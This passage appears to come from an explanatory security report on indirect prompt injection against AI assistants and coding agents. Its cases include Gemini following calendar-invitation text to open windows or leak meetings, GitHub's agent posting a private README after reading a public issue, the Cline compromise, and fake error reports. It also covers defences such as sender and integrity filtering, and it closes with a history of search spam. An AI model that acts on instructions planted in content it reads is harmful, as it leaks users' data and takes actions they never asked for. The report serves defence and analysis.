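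A more fundamental change would be to track where each piece of text came from and use that to decide what it may influence. Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, which it describes as research. Applied to Copilot, it might let the assistant compare a vendor's e-mail with the budget but prevent the e-mail from causing the budget to be sent outside the company. This would address the scope violation directly, without depending on a filter to recognise the e-mail as hostile.

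### Why so few real attacks are on record

Researchers discovered most of these vulnerabilities. Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, and Cato reports none for ReLeak. Aim Security and Cato both sell protection for AI systems, so they had a commercial reason to publicise any victim they found. Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 prominent studies and incidents involving released AI products, but their collection mixes demonstrations with real attacks and can't show how often criminals use these methods.

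Microsoft is also in a good position to look for signs of exploitation, because it runs both the mail service and the assistant and can search its records for a method once it understands the flaw. But Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected without explaining which records Microsoft searched or how far back they went. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the more cautious phrase "no known exploitation", which is about as much as a search of records can establish.

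Victims are much less likely to notice. They don't have to open the e-mail, and the EchoLeak researchers could keep Copilot from naming it as a source. A company's security team may not notice either. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an e-mail made the tool search a connected Gmail account and send data to an outside address. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. The theft that Varonis demonstrated also escaped the security software on users' devices.

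Widespread theft would probably have left some trace by now, if only because stolen documents tend to surface, but a few targeted thefts could easily have gone unnoticed. Attackers may also have had little need for these methods while ordinary phishing still worked.

Outside researchers can't measure how often people attempt these attacks by crawling e-mail, as Khodayari and colleagues did with public web pages, because mailboxes are private. Mail providers could count the e-mails that contain instructions to assistants, including those that fail to affect the assistant. Microsoft has already published a similar count of e-mailed links designed to write to an assistant's memory.

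## Calendar invitations read by Google's Gemini

A stranger needs only a person's e-mail address to send them a calendar invitation. Under Google Calendar's most permissive setting, the invitation appears in the recipient's calendar before they have accepted or even seen it. If they later ask Gemini what is on their calendar today, it reads the stranger's text along with the day's other events.

### How a stranger's event reaches the assistant

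Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings. "From everyone" automatically adds any invitation sent directly to the user's address. "Only if the sender is known" adds invitations from known senders and leaves the rest in the inbox. Under the strictest setting, an event appears only after the user replies to the invitation by e-mail.

With the "From everyone" setting, a spam filter offers little protection. Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* warns that the event appears on the calendar even if the filter sends the invitation e-mail to the spam folder.

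An attacker can also get a calendar invitation retrieved more easily than an email, which usually has to match the subject of the user's question. A question about Saturday retrieves Saturday's events, whatever they are about, and the sender of an invitation chooses its date. Few people have so many events in a day that an assistant would need to leave some out.

Spammers used calendar invitations before AI assistants could read them. In August 2019, The Verge's *How to keep spam from invading your Google Calendar* described unwanted events that carried spam links. Statt's *Google says a fix for that obnoxious Calendar spam issue* reported that Google acknowledged the problem the next month and said it was working on a fix. The spam events could do harm only if a person clicked the link.

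### What one invitation could make Gemini do

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what could happen when Gemini reads such an event. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's e-mail address and can send an invitation or an e-mail, or share a file, but has no special knowledge of machine learning and no access to Gemini's internals. Their examples include a burglar, a marketer, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is.

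Nassi and colleagues ran the tests on their own accounts, using Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. In most tests, the injected text was in the title of an invitation. It had no effect until the user asked about upcoming events. They call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to act, but only by doing something people do several times a day.

The paper lists 14 scenarios, shown here with the researchers' risk ratings.

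| What the attack affects | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemini's answers in one conversation | Abusive messages (high), promotion of an investment (medium), phishing links (very high) |
| Gemini's saved memory | Disinformation (low) |
| The calendar | Deleted or added events (medium) |
| The home | Opened windows (critical), a boiler switched on (high), lights switched on or off (high) |
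| Apps on an Android phone | Video of the user streamed through Zoom (critical), stolen e-mail data (critical), a worm (critical), stolen meeting titles (very high), the user's location (high), a downloaded file (medium) |

Three of the 14 scenarios are not new demonstrations. Because Gemini recommended an investment and supplied a link in one test, the researchers infer that phishing would work. They also infer that an attacker could extend the theft of e-mail data into a worm that sends itself to the victim's contacts. The disinformation scenario relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger.

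The other 11 range from false statements to physical effects. In one test, Google Assistant read out an invented medical diagnosis mixed with abuse. In another, Gemini opened the windows in the user's flat after the user asked for the week's events and thanked it for the answer.

Google had designed Gemini to make it difficult for content in one service to trigger actions in another. A main model plans the work and starts separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. The agents don't share their working material, and only the main model can start another agent. But the calendar agent has to report the events it finds, including their titles, to the main model. The stranger's text in the invitation's title therefore reached the main model, which could control the home.

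### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that the car industry uses to assess cybersecurity risks. They gave each attack a score from 0 to 3 on six factors, with higher scores for attacks that are easier to carry out, and took the average:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

A typical invitation attack needs only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2) and the victim's email address (2). The attacker can prepare it in less than a day (3) and send it at any time (3). A routine question from the user then sets it off (2). The six scores in parentheses average 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

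The researchers rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately and took the worst of the four ratings as the impact. They then used a table to convert likelihood and impact into a risk level. Opening the windows was rated a critical risk because someone could photograph the resident through them. The danger of a burglar climbing in was rated severe, which alone would have made the overall risk only "very high".

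These ratings measure how easily someone could try an attack and how bad the result could be. None of the six factors covers how reliably Gemini obeyed or how many people attempt such attacks, so the ratings are little guide to how often an attack would happen, and "very likely" is not a probability.

The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of the 14 scenarios in that range, or 71%. The researchers may have counted the Zoom scenario twice, since they demonstrated it with both an invitation and an e-mail. That would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion.

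### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement for the paper, Google said it had made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, improved its handling of suspicious links, and added classifiers to detect injected text. It said it had tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations.

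Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on released products. Google may have meant that nobody had used the techniques against real victims. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that attacks of this type are "exceedingly rare". It also quotes Andy Wen, a security director for Google Workspace, saying the problem is "going to be with us for a while".

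Nassi and colleagues proposed their own defences, including stricter separation between agents and a check on whether outside data had changed what Gemini was about to do. They calculated that these would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They based this on new scores rather than a test, and assumed that an attacker would now need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation.

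Google's listed changes and the defences the researchers scored all apply after the invitation has entered the calendar. The researchers knew about the setting that limits entry to known senders, but expected most people to keep the default. They also pointed out that a spouse, boss or former friend would usually count as known.

### A later invitation that exposed meetings

In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported in *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* that an invitation could still make Gemini reveal private meetings. The injected text was in the event's description. When the user asked whether they were free on a certain day, Gemini replied that the slot was free, but it also created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that summary.

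Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts. Miggo thinks this model missed the text because each step resembled something a user might reasonably ask for. The request was harmful only because it came from someone other than the user, and the wording did not show that. Google confirmed the flaw and blocked the attack.

The improved link handling could not have helped, because the attack sent the data out through the calendar itself. A request for confirmation might have stopped the attack, but the user saw only the harmless answer. Google may not have treated creating an event as a sensitive action, or it may not yet have added the new confirmations to this feature.

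The date of Miggo's test is also uncertain. Its example concerns Saturday 19 July, which fits 2025, so the test may have come only weeks after Google sent its statement in June. But Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier research, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

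Miggo's success shows that rerunning old attacks with variations was not enough to protect Gemini from a new one. As long as the calendar accepts events from everyone, anyone who knows the victim's address can exploit any gap Google has missed.

Miggo used ordinary language and no special equipment, which also casts doubt on the assumption that better defences would limit attacks to well-equipped experts. This is an imperfect test of that assumption, however, because Google had not adopted the researchers' full set of defences.

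A similar flaw, GeminiJack, affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. It exposed data from corporate Gmail, Calendar and Docs. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records that the flaw was fixed before it caused any actual harm.

### Limiting entry to known senders

Google introduced stricter calendar settings because of spam, well before these attacks on Gemini. In December 2021, it announced an option, off by default, to add events only after the user had replied (Google, 2021). This was effective against spam, but users had to deal with every invitation by hand, including those from colleagues. Google added the known-senders option in July 2022 as a compromise.

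Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines a known sender as someone in the user's company domain or contacts, or someone the user has interacted with before. Invitations from anyone else arrive by e-mail and enter the calendar only if the user accepts them.

This would keep out strangers, the attackers both teams of researchers had in mind, without requiring Google to recognise injected text. It would not keep out a malicious colleague or a criminal who has taken over a contact's account. The domain rule is especially broad in a large organisation such as a university, where it can cover thousands of people the user has never met. An attacker who controls any one of their accounts counts as known to everyone else.

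The stranger's text also still arrives in the inbox, where Gemini may read it. Nassi and colleagues used e-mail subject lines to start the Zoom stream and to steal e-mail data, so some attackers might switch from invitations to e-mail. Their message would still have to get past the spam filter, and the user would have to ask Gemini about their mail.

Under the stricter setting, a first invitation from a new client, doctor or recruiter doesn't appear in the calendar until the user responds, so the user may miss the meeting. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* therefore explains how to switch to "From everyone". Calendly sells scheduling software, so it has a commercial reason to want every invitation to appear. The stricter setting may also reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Google's warning about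 this discourages people from choosing the setting.

### Brown University's change of default

Brown University initially let users decide whether to turn on the known-senders setting, and *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* (Oliveira, 2025) explained how to do so in December 2025. Three months later, the university made the setting the default for everyone, as *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (Grossi, 2026) announced on 13 March.

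The reason was a worldwide rise in "calendar phishing", in which an event contains a link to a page that steals passwords or installs malware. These events were getting past the university's security and anti-phishing services. Grossi doesn't mention AI assistants, but the change protects them too, because it controls who can add events to the calendar rather than what they contain.

Changing a default affects even people who would never look for the setting. According to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, an administrator's choice applies to new calendars and to existing ones whose owners have not set their own preference. Brown also let people switch back, but warned that doing so would expose them to more phishing.

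Grossi expected the change to be hardest on people who often schedule meetings with outsiders and on staff who manage someone else's calendar. The notice suggests an e-mail filter that collects outside invitations in one place. Calendar owners can also let the people who manage their calendars see unanswered invitations.

Mount Holyoke College had made the same change on 1 December 2025. Neither institution's page gives the number of unwanted events before and after the change, so these examples show that it is practical but not how many attacks it prevents.

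### Google's present default

Chrome Unboxed reported that when Google added the known-senders option in 2022, "From everyone" remained the default. On 14 August 2026, Google began to let administrators restrict which of the three settings their users can choose. Previously, any user could override the organisation's choice. The new control starts at "From everyone", according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, so an organisation that changes nothing probably still accepts events from strangers.

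The default for personal accounts is less clear. Google's help page for users doesn't give one. Calendly says the default is to show a banner saying that an event from an unknown sender is not yet in the calendar. Google may have given some accounts a stricter default, or Calendly may have based its description on accounts whose administrators had changed the setting. Personal accounts have no administrator, so their owners would have to check the setting themselves.

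Also in August 2026, Google began to let Workspace users block individual people in Calendar, according to Android Authority (2026). Blocking stops further invitations from people the user already knows to be a nuisance, but not the first invitation from a stranger. In both Miggo's test and the earlier experiments, the attack could begin the next time the user asked about their day.

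## Public issues and repositories read by coding agents

An attacker can often reach a public software project's coding agent with just a free account on the site that hosts the project, because such projects invite the public to post there. Coding agents can also run programs, and some work in environments that contain the credentials used to publish software, so an attack on one project can spread to everyone who installs its product.

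### How a public software project works

A repository is a shared folder that holds a project's code and records every change and who made it. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub, a hosting site. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has chosen can open a private one. A company often has both kinds, such as a public repository for its app and private ones for unreleased products.

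If the app crashes on someone's phone, they can open an issue, a public post with a title, a description and room for comments. A programmer who knows how to fix the bug can copy the repository, change the copy and send a pull request, which is a request for the maintainers, the people who run the project, to merge the change into the original. A stranger can propose code but can't add it to the app without a maintainer's agreement.

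A project's volunteers could stop strangers from writing to it, but they would lose most of their bug reports and free fixes. Many useful reports come from first-time reporters who write only because something has just broken.

Popular projects get more of these messages than their maintainers can answer, so the maintainers automate some of the work. An automated workflow is a series of steps that a computer runs after an event, such as the opening of a new issue, or at a set time, such as midnight. It can test a pull request or publish the latest version of the app, though it needs credentials to publish. GitHub's system for running these workflows is GitHub Actions. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, in which a team describes a job in ordinary language and an AI agent carries it out. One suggested job is triage, or sorting new issues.

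### What a coding agent reads

| Material | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The project's own files | Maintainers, and anyone whose changes they have merged |
| Instruction files, which tell agents how to work on the project | The same people |
| Issues and comments in a public repository | Usually anyone with an account |
| Pull requests that nobody has merged yet | Usually anyone with an account |
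| Dependencies, the outside software that the project uses | The publishers of each package |
| Error logs | The program, and sometimes anyone who can send it a report |

The first two rows are fairly safe when an agent works on its owner's project. They are much less safe when a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository and asks an agent to get it running, because a stranger wrote everything in it, including the instruction file the agent is meant to follow. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* mentions malware that arrived this way, through repositories that an AI coding tool opened automatically.

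Agents don't need all of this material for every job. In April 2026, GitHub's *Weekly Update* announced an option to run an agent without loading AGENTS.md, a common instruction file, and recommended it for triage and reporting. Issues are harder to leave out because an agent has to read them to triage them.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever a person or another automated process assigned an issue to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

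Anyone able to open an issue in the public repository could give this agent text to read. Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent then fetched the README files, which introduce a project, from one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment.

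The attacker needed no access to the private repository and no way of receiving stolen data, because the agent itself published the data on GitHub through the workflow's ordinary output. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the researchers had to find a way to get data out of Copilot.

GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them after trying several versions of the request. The test used Noma's own repositories, and nobody has reported a real theft by this method. A README is among the less sensitive files in most projects, although the workflow could read other files too.

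According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. When the article appeared, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register. But by mid-July, GitHub's developers were adding a setting for data that moves from private to public repositories, and strict mode would refuse a workflow that tried to allow all such movement.

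### Product flaw or excessive permissions

One interpretation of GitLost is that the workflow was set up badly. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an agentic workflow can't read other repositories by default. Someone has to create an access token that covers them and add it to the workflow. Expert Insights describes an "over-permissioned workflow" combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. On this view, an organisation is at fault if it gives an agent its private files and then lets the public write to that agent.

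The other reading is that GitHub built a product in which this mistake was easy to make. One of the product's selling points is that it can work across several repositories, and the June announcement quotes a customer praising this ability. GitHub also knew about the danger. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse legitimate channels, and it names public issues and comments as places where a manipulated agent could leak secrets.

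Their design keeps passwords and tokens away from the agent and holds back its writes until it has finished. Automatic checks then limit the number and type of changes, moderate the content and remove anything that looks like a secret. These checks are useful against stolen passwords and floods of spam, but a private README may contain no passwords or spam, so it could pass every check even though it is confidential.

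In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an issue in a public repository could lead an agent to disclose private information through GitHub's MCP server, which connects outside agents to the site. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison recognised that the attack combined private data, hostile text and a way to send the data out. The same combination later made EchoLeak possible.

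Both readings seem partly right. The excessive permissions explain how the agent could reach the private file, but not why the system let it post the contents publicly. GitHub had recorded one repository as private and the other as public. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, says that the system already labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching the wrong place. Only GitHub could add that block for all users, including those who are careless with tokens.

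InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that the line between public and private repositories held only while every reader of the code was a human employee. That overstates it a little, since ordinary software has long read private code too, though it doesn't change its task because of a sentence in an issue.

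### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. Its compromise in February 2026 also began with an issue, but this was a real attack, and it affected other people's computers.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that on 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude analysed new issues. They let any GitHub user start it and let Claude run commands. The workflow was only permitted to read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a store of saved files with another workflow, which published a nightly test version of Cline and held the credentials for doing so. Someone who got Claude to run their code could reach those credentials by tampering with the shared files.

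The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) records that he tried to contact Cline three more times over the next five weeks and got no useful answer. He published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had probably used it. Bargury found a hostile issue from 28 January in public archives of GitHub activity, and it copied Khan's tests (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). Khan had run those tests on a public copy of Cline's repository to avoid touching the real one, and Bargury thinks the attacker found them there. The hostile issue came 27 days after Khan's private report, so a prompt reply from Cline could have prevented the attack.

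Cline replaced its credentials after Khan's publication, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. On 10 February, Khan passed on a message from an anonymous person who claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, an unknown person used the token Cline had failed to delete to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added step that installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's computer.

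Cline withdrew its recommendation of that version about eight hours later and published a clean one. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a report for StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That is roughly the tool's normal traffic, based on an estimate of 90,000 downloads a week in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Downloads include those by automated systems, so the figure isn't a count of people. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors, which have far more users.

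How serious the incident was depends on whether one counts the harm done or the access gained. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public record of Cline's security advisory, rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and nothing else in the package had changed. Bargury disagrees and calls the incident "as high as it gets", even though the evidence suggests that the attacker wanted to demonstrate the flaw. Likhith notes that OpenClaw keeps running in the background with broad access to the machine, and that some older versions had a critical flaw. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed, so the harm seems to have been small, but mainly because of what the attacker chose to install.

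Cline removed its AI workflows for issues and pull requests, stopped the publishing workflows from using shared files, and revoked the right token. It now publishes to npm with a short-lived proof of identity from GitHub, so there is no stored token to steal. Likhith reports that legitimate releases used this method before the attack, and that its absence from version 2.3.0 helped StepSecurity flag that release within 14 minutes. If so, the attacker used a token that Cline's normal releases no longer needed.

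GitHub later closed this kind of route for other projects. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that, since June, a workflow that an outsider can start may generally read the main version's shared store but not write to it. The announcement doesn't mention Cline. The change causes little disruption, because the restricted workflows still run and can use files that a trusted workflow has saved.

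### False error reports

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security showed that strangers can write to an app's error log. Many apps send their crash reports to Sentry, a monitoring service, and the address for these reports is often visible in the code of a public website. Anyone who finds the address can send a false report, which a developer's agent may read when it looks for bugs to fix. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 organisations with exposed addresses. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*.

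Those two numbers show that the method worked outside a laboratory, but they don't give a success rate, since it isn't clear how many agents read a false report. Hackread's *Agentjacking* names Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex among the affected tools. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet contacted it. Restricting who may write to the repository would not have helped, because the text arrived through a different service and looked like output from the developer's own program.

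### Accepting text only from trusted contributors

GitHub can filter what an agent reads by the author's relationship to the project. This feature, called integrity filtering, removes text below a chosen integrity level before it reaches the model. GitHub defines the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main version |
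| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from people who contribute code, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including posts from people with no history in the project |

Like Google Calendar's known-senders setting, the filter sorts content by who it comes from, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. To get past it, an attacker needs a different relationship to the project, and someone inside the project has to grant the "approved" level. A maintainer can also let a single outside issue through by labelling it. GitHub Next warns that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, since everything posted from that account counts as approved.

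"Approved" is now the default for public repositories. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced this in March, well before Noma published GitLost, so it isn't obvious why the filter didn't remove Noma's issue. The workflow may have been set to accept everyone, or the text may have reached the model by a path that the filter didn't cover. Noma's researchers may also have posted the issue from an account in the test organisation, which the filter would have treated as trusted. In that case, a real outsider's attack might have failed under the default setting.

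The limit interferes most with triage. A person who reports a first bug and has never contributed code falls in the lowest level, so the default hides the issues that a triage agent is supposed to sort. GitHub's *Example* suggests "unapproved" for such work, which still leaves out many ordinary users. It reserves the lowest level for jobs such as spam detection, in which the agent changes nothing on GitHub directly. Cline's developers had a similar choice about who could start their agent, and they let anyone do it.

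A project that accepts issues from the public needs to consider both who can start an agent and who can write what it reads. In June, GitHub (2026) previewed rules that let administrators decide which people and events may start a workflow. These rules would stop a stranger from starting an agent at will, but an agent that a maintainer starts may still read a stranger's comment.

GitHub has also restricted a type of workflow that has access to the project's secrets and runs when a pull request arrives from outside. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that such a workflow is safe if it runs only the project's own code, but developers often make it also run code from the pull request. GitHub scheduled a default block for 2 December 2026 that applies only to public repositories, and projects that need this type of workflow can explicitly allow it.

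### Limiting what the agent can read and publish

An agent that could read only the public repository could not have leaked Noma's private README, whatever instructions the issue contained. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi traces the problem to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from. Restricting the agent to one repository removes that mismatch but also prevents useful work, such as updating a shared component in ten repositories at once.

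By default, an agent gets no token for other repositories. If someone supplies one that covers fifty repositories and the workflow doesn't list which ones it needs, GitHub's filter allows all fifty. Whoever created the token therefore sets the limit, and may have created it for another purpose without thinking about the agent.

A short list of permissions can be misleading, as it was in the Cline case. Cline's triage agent could barely change anything on GitHub directly, but it could run commands, and shared files connected it to a far more powerful workflow. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, a simple way to separate reading from acting, since triage requires neither ability.

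A person can also check an agent's work before it takes effect. For code changes, GitHub recommends that the agent open a pull request, which a maintainer then reviews like anyone else's. Comments usually appear without review. If Noma's workflow had held its comment for approval, a maintainer would have had a good chance of noticing a private file in it. But somebody has to read every comment under this approach, and people who approve dozens of routine ones a day may stop looking closely.

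On 23 July, GitHub began previewing approvals for some automated changes to issues, such as labels and closures. *Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026) cautions that "approval is not authorization". An approval step controls only the actions that pass through it. Cline told Khan that its production releases already needed a maintainer's approval, but the person with the stolen token bypassed that step by publishing directly to npm.

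### Pinned dependencies and whether controls work

The users who installed Cline's altered version could have protected themselves by pinning, which means naming the exact version of a package to install. Without a pin, the installer normally takes the newest version, which for eight hours was the altered one. Likhith also describes a waiting period, two days by default in StepSecurity's product, during which a project rejects any newly published version, on the reasoning that most attacks of this kind are discovered within a day. If every project waited, fewer people would encounter the problem early, but automated monitoring like the kind that caught version 2.3.0 doesn't depend on victims.

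Pinning to an exact version can delay security fixes. In July, GitHub updated older versions of a widely used component to protect against dangerous pull requests. Socket, a company that monitors software packages, notes that projects following a general version number would receive the protection automatically, while those pinned to an exact version would have to update. Pinning limits which code the agent or the developer installs, provided the installer follows the pin, but it doesn't protect against hostile text in an issue or an error report.

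Checking that a control works can be harder than switching it on. After deleting what they believed was the exposed token, Cline's staff checked npm's management page for their organisation, which showed no active tokens. The page had omitted the exposed token, which stayed valid for another eight days. Trying to use the old token would have been a better test than looking for it in a list. A team can also test its other limits directly, by posting a harmless issue from an outside account to see whether the text reaches its agent, or by asking the agent for a file in a repository it isn't supposed to read.

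## How search engines raised the cost of search spam

Search engines dealt with adversarial content long before AI agents existed. Search spam consists of pages or links made to rank higher in search than their worth to readers warrants. It is mostly a business, and spammers keep using a trick as long as it earns more than it costs. For much of the history of search spam, search engines made one trick expensive or worthless, and spammers usually moved to another.

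### From counting words to counting links

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words, and adding words took almost no effort. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes how a pornography site could appear in unrelated searches by adding thousands of keywords to its home page in colours that made them invisible to visitors. Other spammers put search terms into thousands of web addresses that all led to the same machine, because many engines gave extra weight to words in an address. Hidden text is still in use, and Walsh reported in August 2026 that white-on-white text had turned up in a US court filing.

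Search companies employed people to find spam pages and remove them from the index. This was slow and expensive, while spammers could replace a removed page at almost no cost.

Ranking pages by their links raised the price, because a link normally has to come from somebody else's site. The best-known method, PageRank, gives each page p a score:

r(p) = α × (sum of r(q) / ω(q) over all pages q that link to p) + (1 − α) / N

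Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets a fixed score of 0.15/N, even if no page links to it.

A spammer who couldn't earn links could buy them or build pages to supply them, exploiting the fixed score that every page receives. A new page that links only to the spammer's site passes on 0.85 × 0.15/N. A thousand such pages give the site 127.5/N, which is 850 times the score of a page with no incoming links. Abu-Nimeh and Chen (2010) describe the same weakness in *Proliferation and detection of blog spam*. Ranking pages by their links had made spam more expensive, but only by the cost of producing pages in bulk.

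### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed giving the fixed score only to sites that a person had checked. Their method, TrustRank, relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It uses the PageRank formula but replaces 1/N with a value that is positive for the checked sites and zero for all others. A thousand fake pages then have no trust to pass on, however they link to each other. The spammer needs a link from a checked site, or from a site that can be reached from a checked site by following links. Trust also shrinks with each link followed, and a page with hundreds of links passes little trust through each one.

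The researchers tested this on 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, then a major search engine. They looked for starting points whose links led to many other sites, but many of the top-ranked candidates were spammers' copies of a popular web directory. They therefore kept only sites listed in the major directories, examined the top 1,250 by hand and chose 178. Each was run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company, which made it less likely to turn into spam later.

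To measure the effect, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and checked 50 sites from each group. In the second-highest group, almost 20% of the usable sites were spam. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were.

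TrustRank worked less well further down the ranking. Its top ten groups held only 55% of the good sites in the sample. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't distinguish honest new sites from spam among them. The test also used a saved copy of the web, so spammers had no chance to adapt, and one of the researchers decided which sites were spam.

Gyöngyi and colleagues already knew of two ways a spammer could get links from good sites. One was to publish something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, and wait for people to link to it, which takes some work. The other, posting a link on an unmoderated message board, takes almost no effort.

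### Comment spam and nofollow

*A Quantitative Study of Forum Spamming Using Context-based Analysis* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports that spammers moved to forums and blogs as search engines got better at recognising spam pages. Posting there was usually free and easy to automate. A search engine also couldn't remove a forum just because it contained spam, since the rest might be valuable. The researchers searched for 190 popular keywords together with the names of common forum programs. For 189 of the keywords, forums with spam appeared in the top 20 results for every program. Searches without the program names would have returned fewer forums.

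On 18 January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced "nofollow", a mark that websites can attach to a link so that Google gives it no credit in its rankings. Yahoo and MSN Search supported the plan. Individual bloggers had little to do, because the makers of blogging software agreed to add the mark automatically to every link visitors posted. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, welcomed it as a way to fight the economics of comment spam.

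Nofollow removed the reward for a comment but left the cost of posting it unchanged. A spammer gains from posting as long as

(share of sites without nofollow) × (value of a counted link) > (cost of one comment)

When a program posts the comments, each one takes almost no effort, so spamming is worthwhile even if only a small share of sites is unprotected. Willison relayed a prediction that spammers would continue for this reason. eWeek's *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?*, from the same month, made the same prediction and noted that e-mail spammers keep writing to dead addresses because cleaning their lists is more trouble than sending the messages.

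In September 2005, Niu and colleagues set up three unmoderated blogs with little useful content as bait for spammers. In 339 days the blogs received about 41,000 comments, of which two were legitimate. Half of the comments on the busiest blog arrived in the last 30 days, long after the researchers had stopped writing. Niu and colleagues conclude that most of the spam was meant to raise search rankings. However, the blogs ran on WordPress, one of the first programs to adopt nofollow, so the links probably did not improve rankings, and the spammers may not have checked whether they would.

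In June 2009, Abu-Nimeh and Chen classified more than a million blog comments from the records of a filtering service and found that over 75% were spam. Sites that use such a service may attract more spam than most, so the share across all blogs could have been lower. The researchers note that nofollow doesn't stop readers from clicking a link, so spammers still get some reward even if every site uses it. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog for website owners because most were off-topic or spam.

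These figures don't show that nofollow failed, because its purpose was to protect rankings and none of them measures rankings. But nofollow did little for the people who had to clean up the comments. They needed something that made posting harder or slower, such as a puzzle that a program can't easily solve or a forced delay before each comment, though both also annoy honest visitors.

### Pages shown only to crawlers

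Search engines use crawlers to collect pages and learn what they contain. Some spammers showed the crawler a page full of search terms but sent human visitors to a shop or advertisements. This is called cloaking, and a page that passes visitors on this way is a doorway page. Cloaking gave spammers the benefit of keyword stuffing without putting off customers.

One way to detect cloaking is to visit a page as two different kinds of visitor and compare the results. Niu and colleagues opened suspicious addresses in a real browser, once as if they had clicked on a search result and once directly, and had a person check any address where the two visits ended in different places. They also recorded where each page sent the browser. On one small blogging site, 3,083 of the 4,714 blogs led to two destinations, both registered by the same person. Blocking a shared destination makes every doorway page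 that leads to it useless at once.

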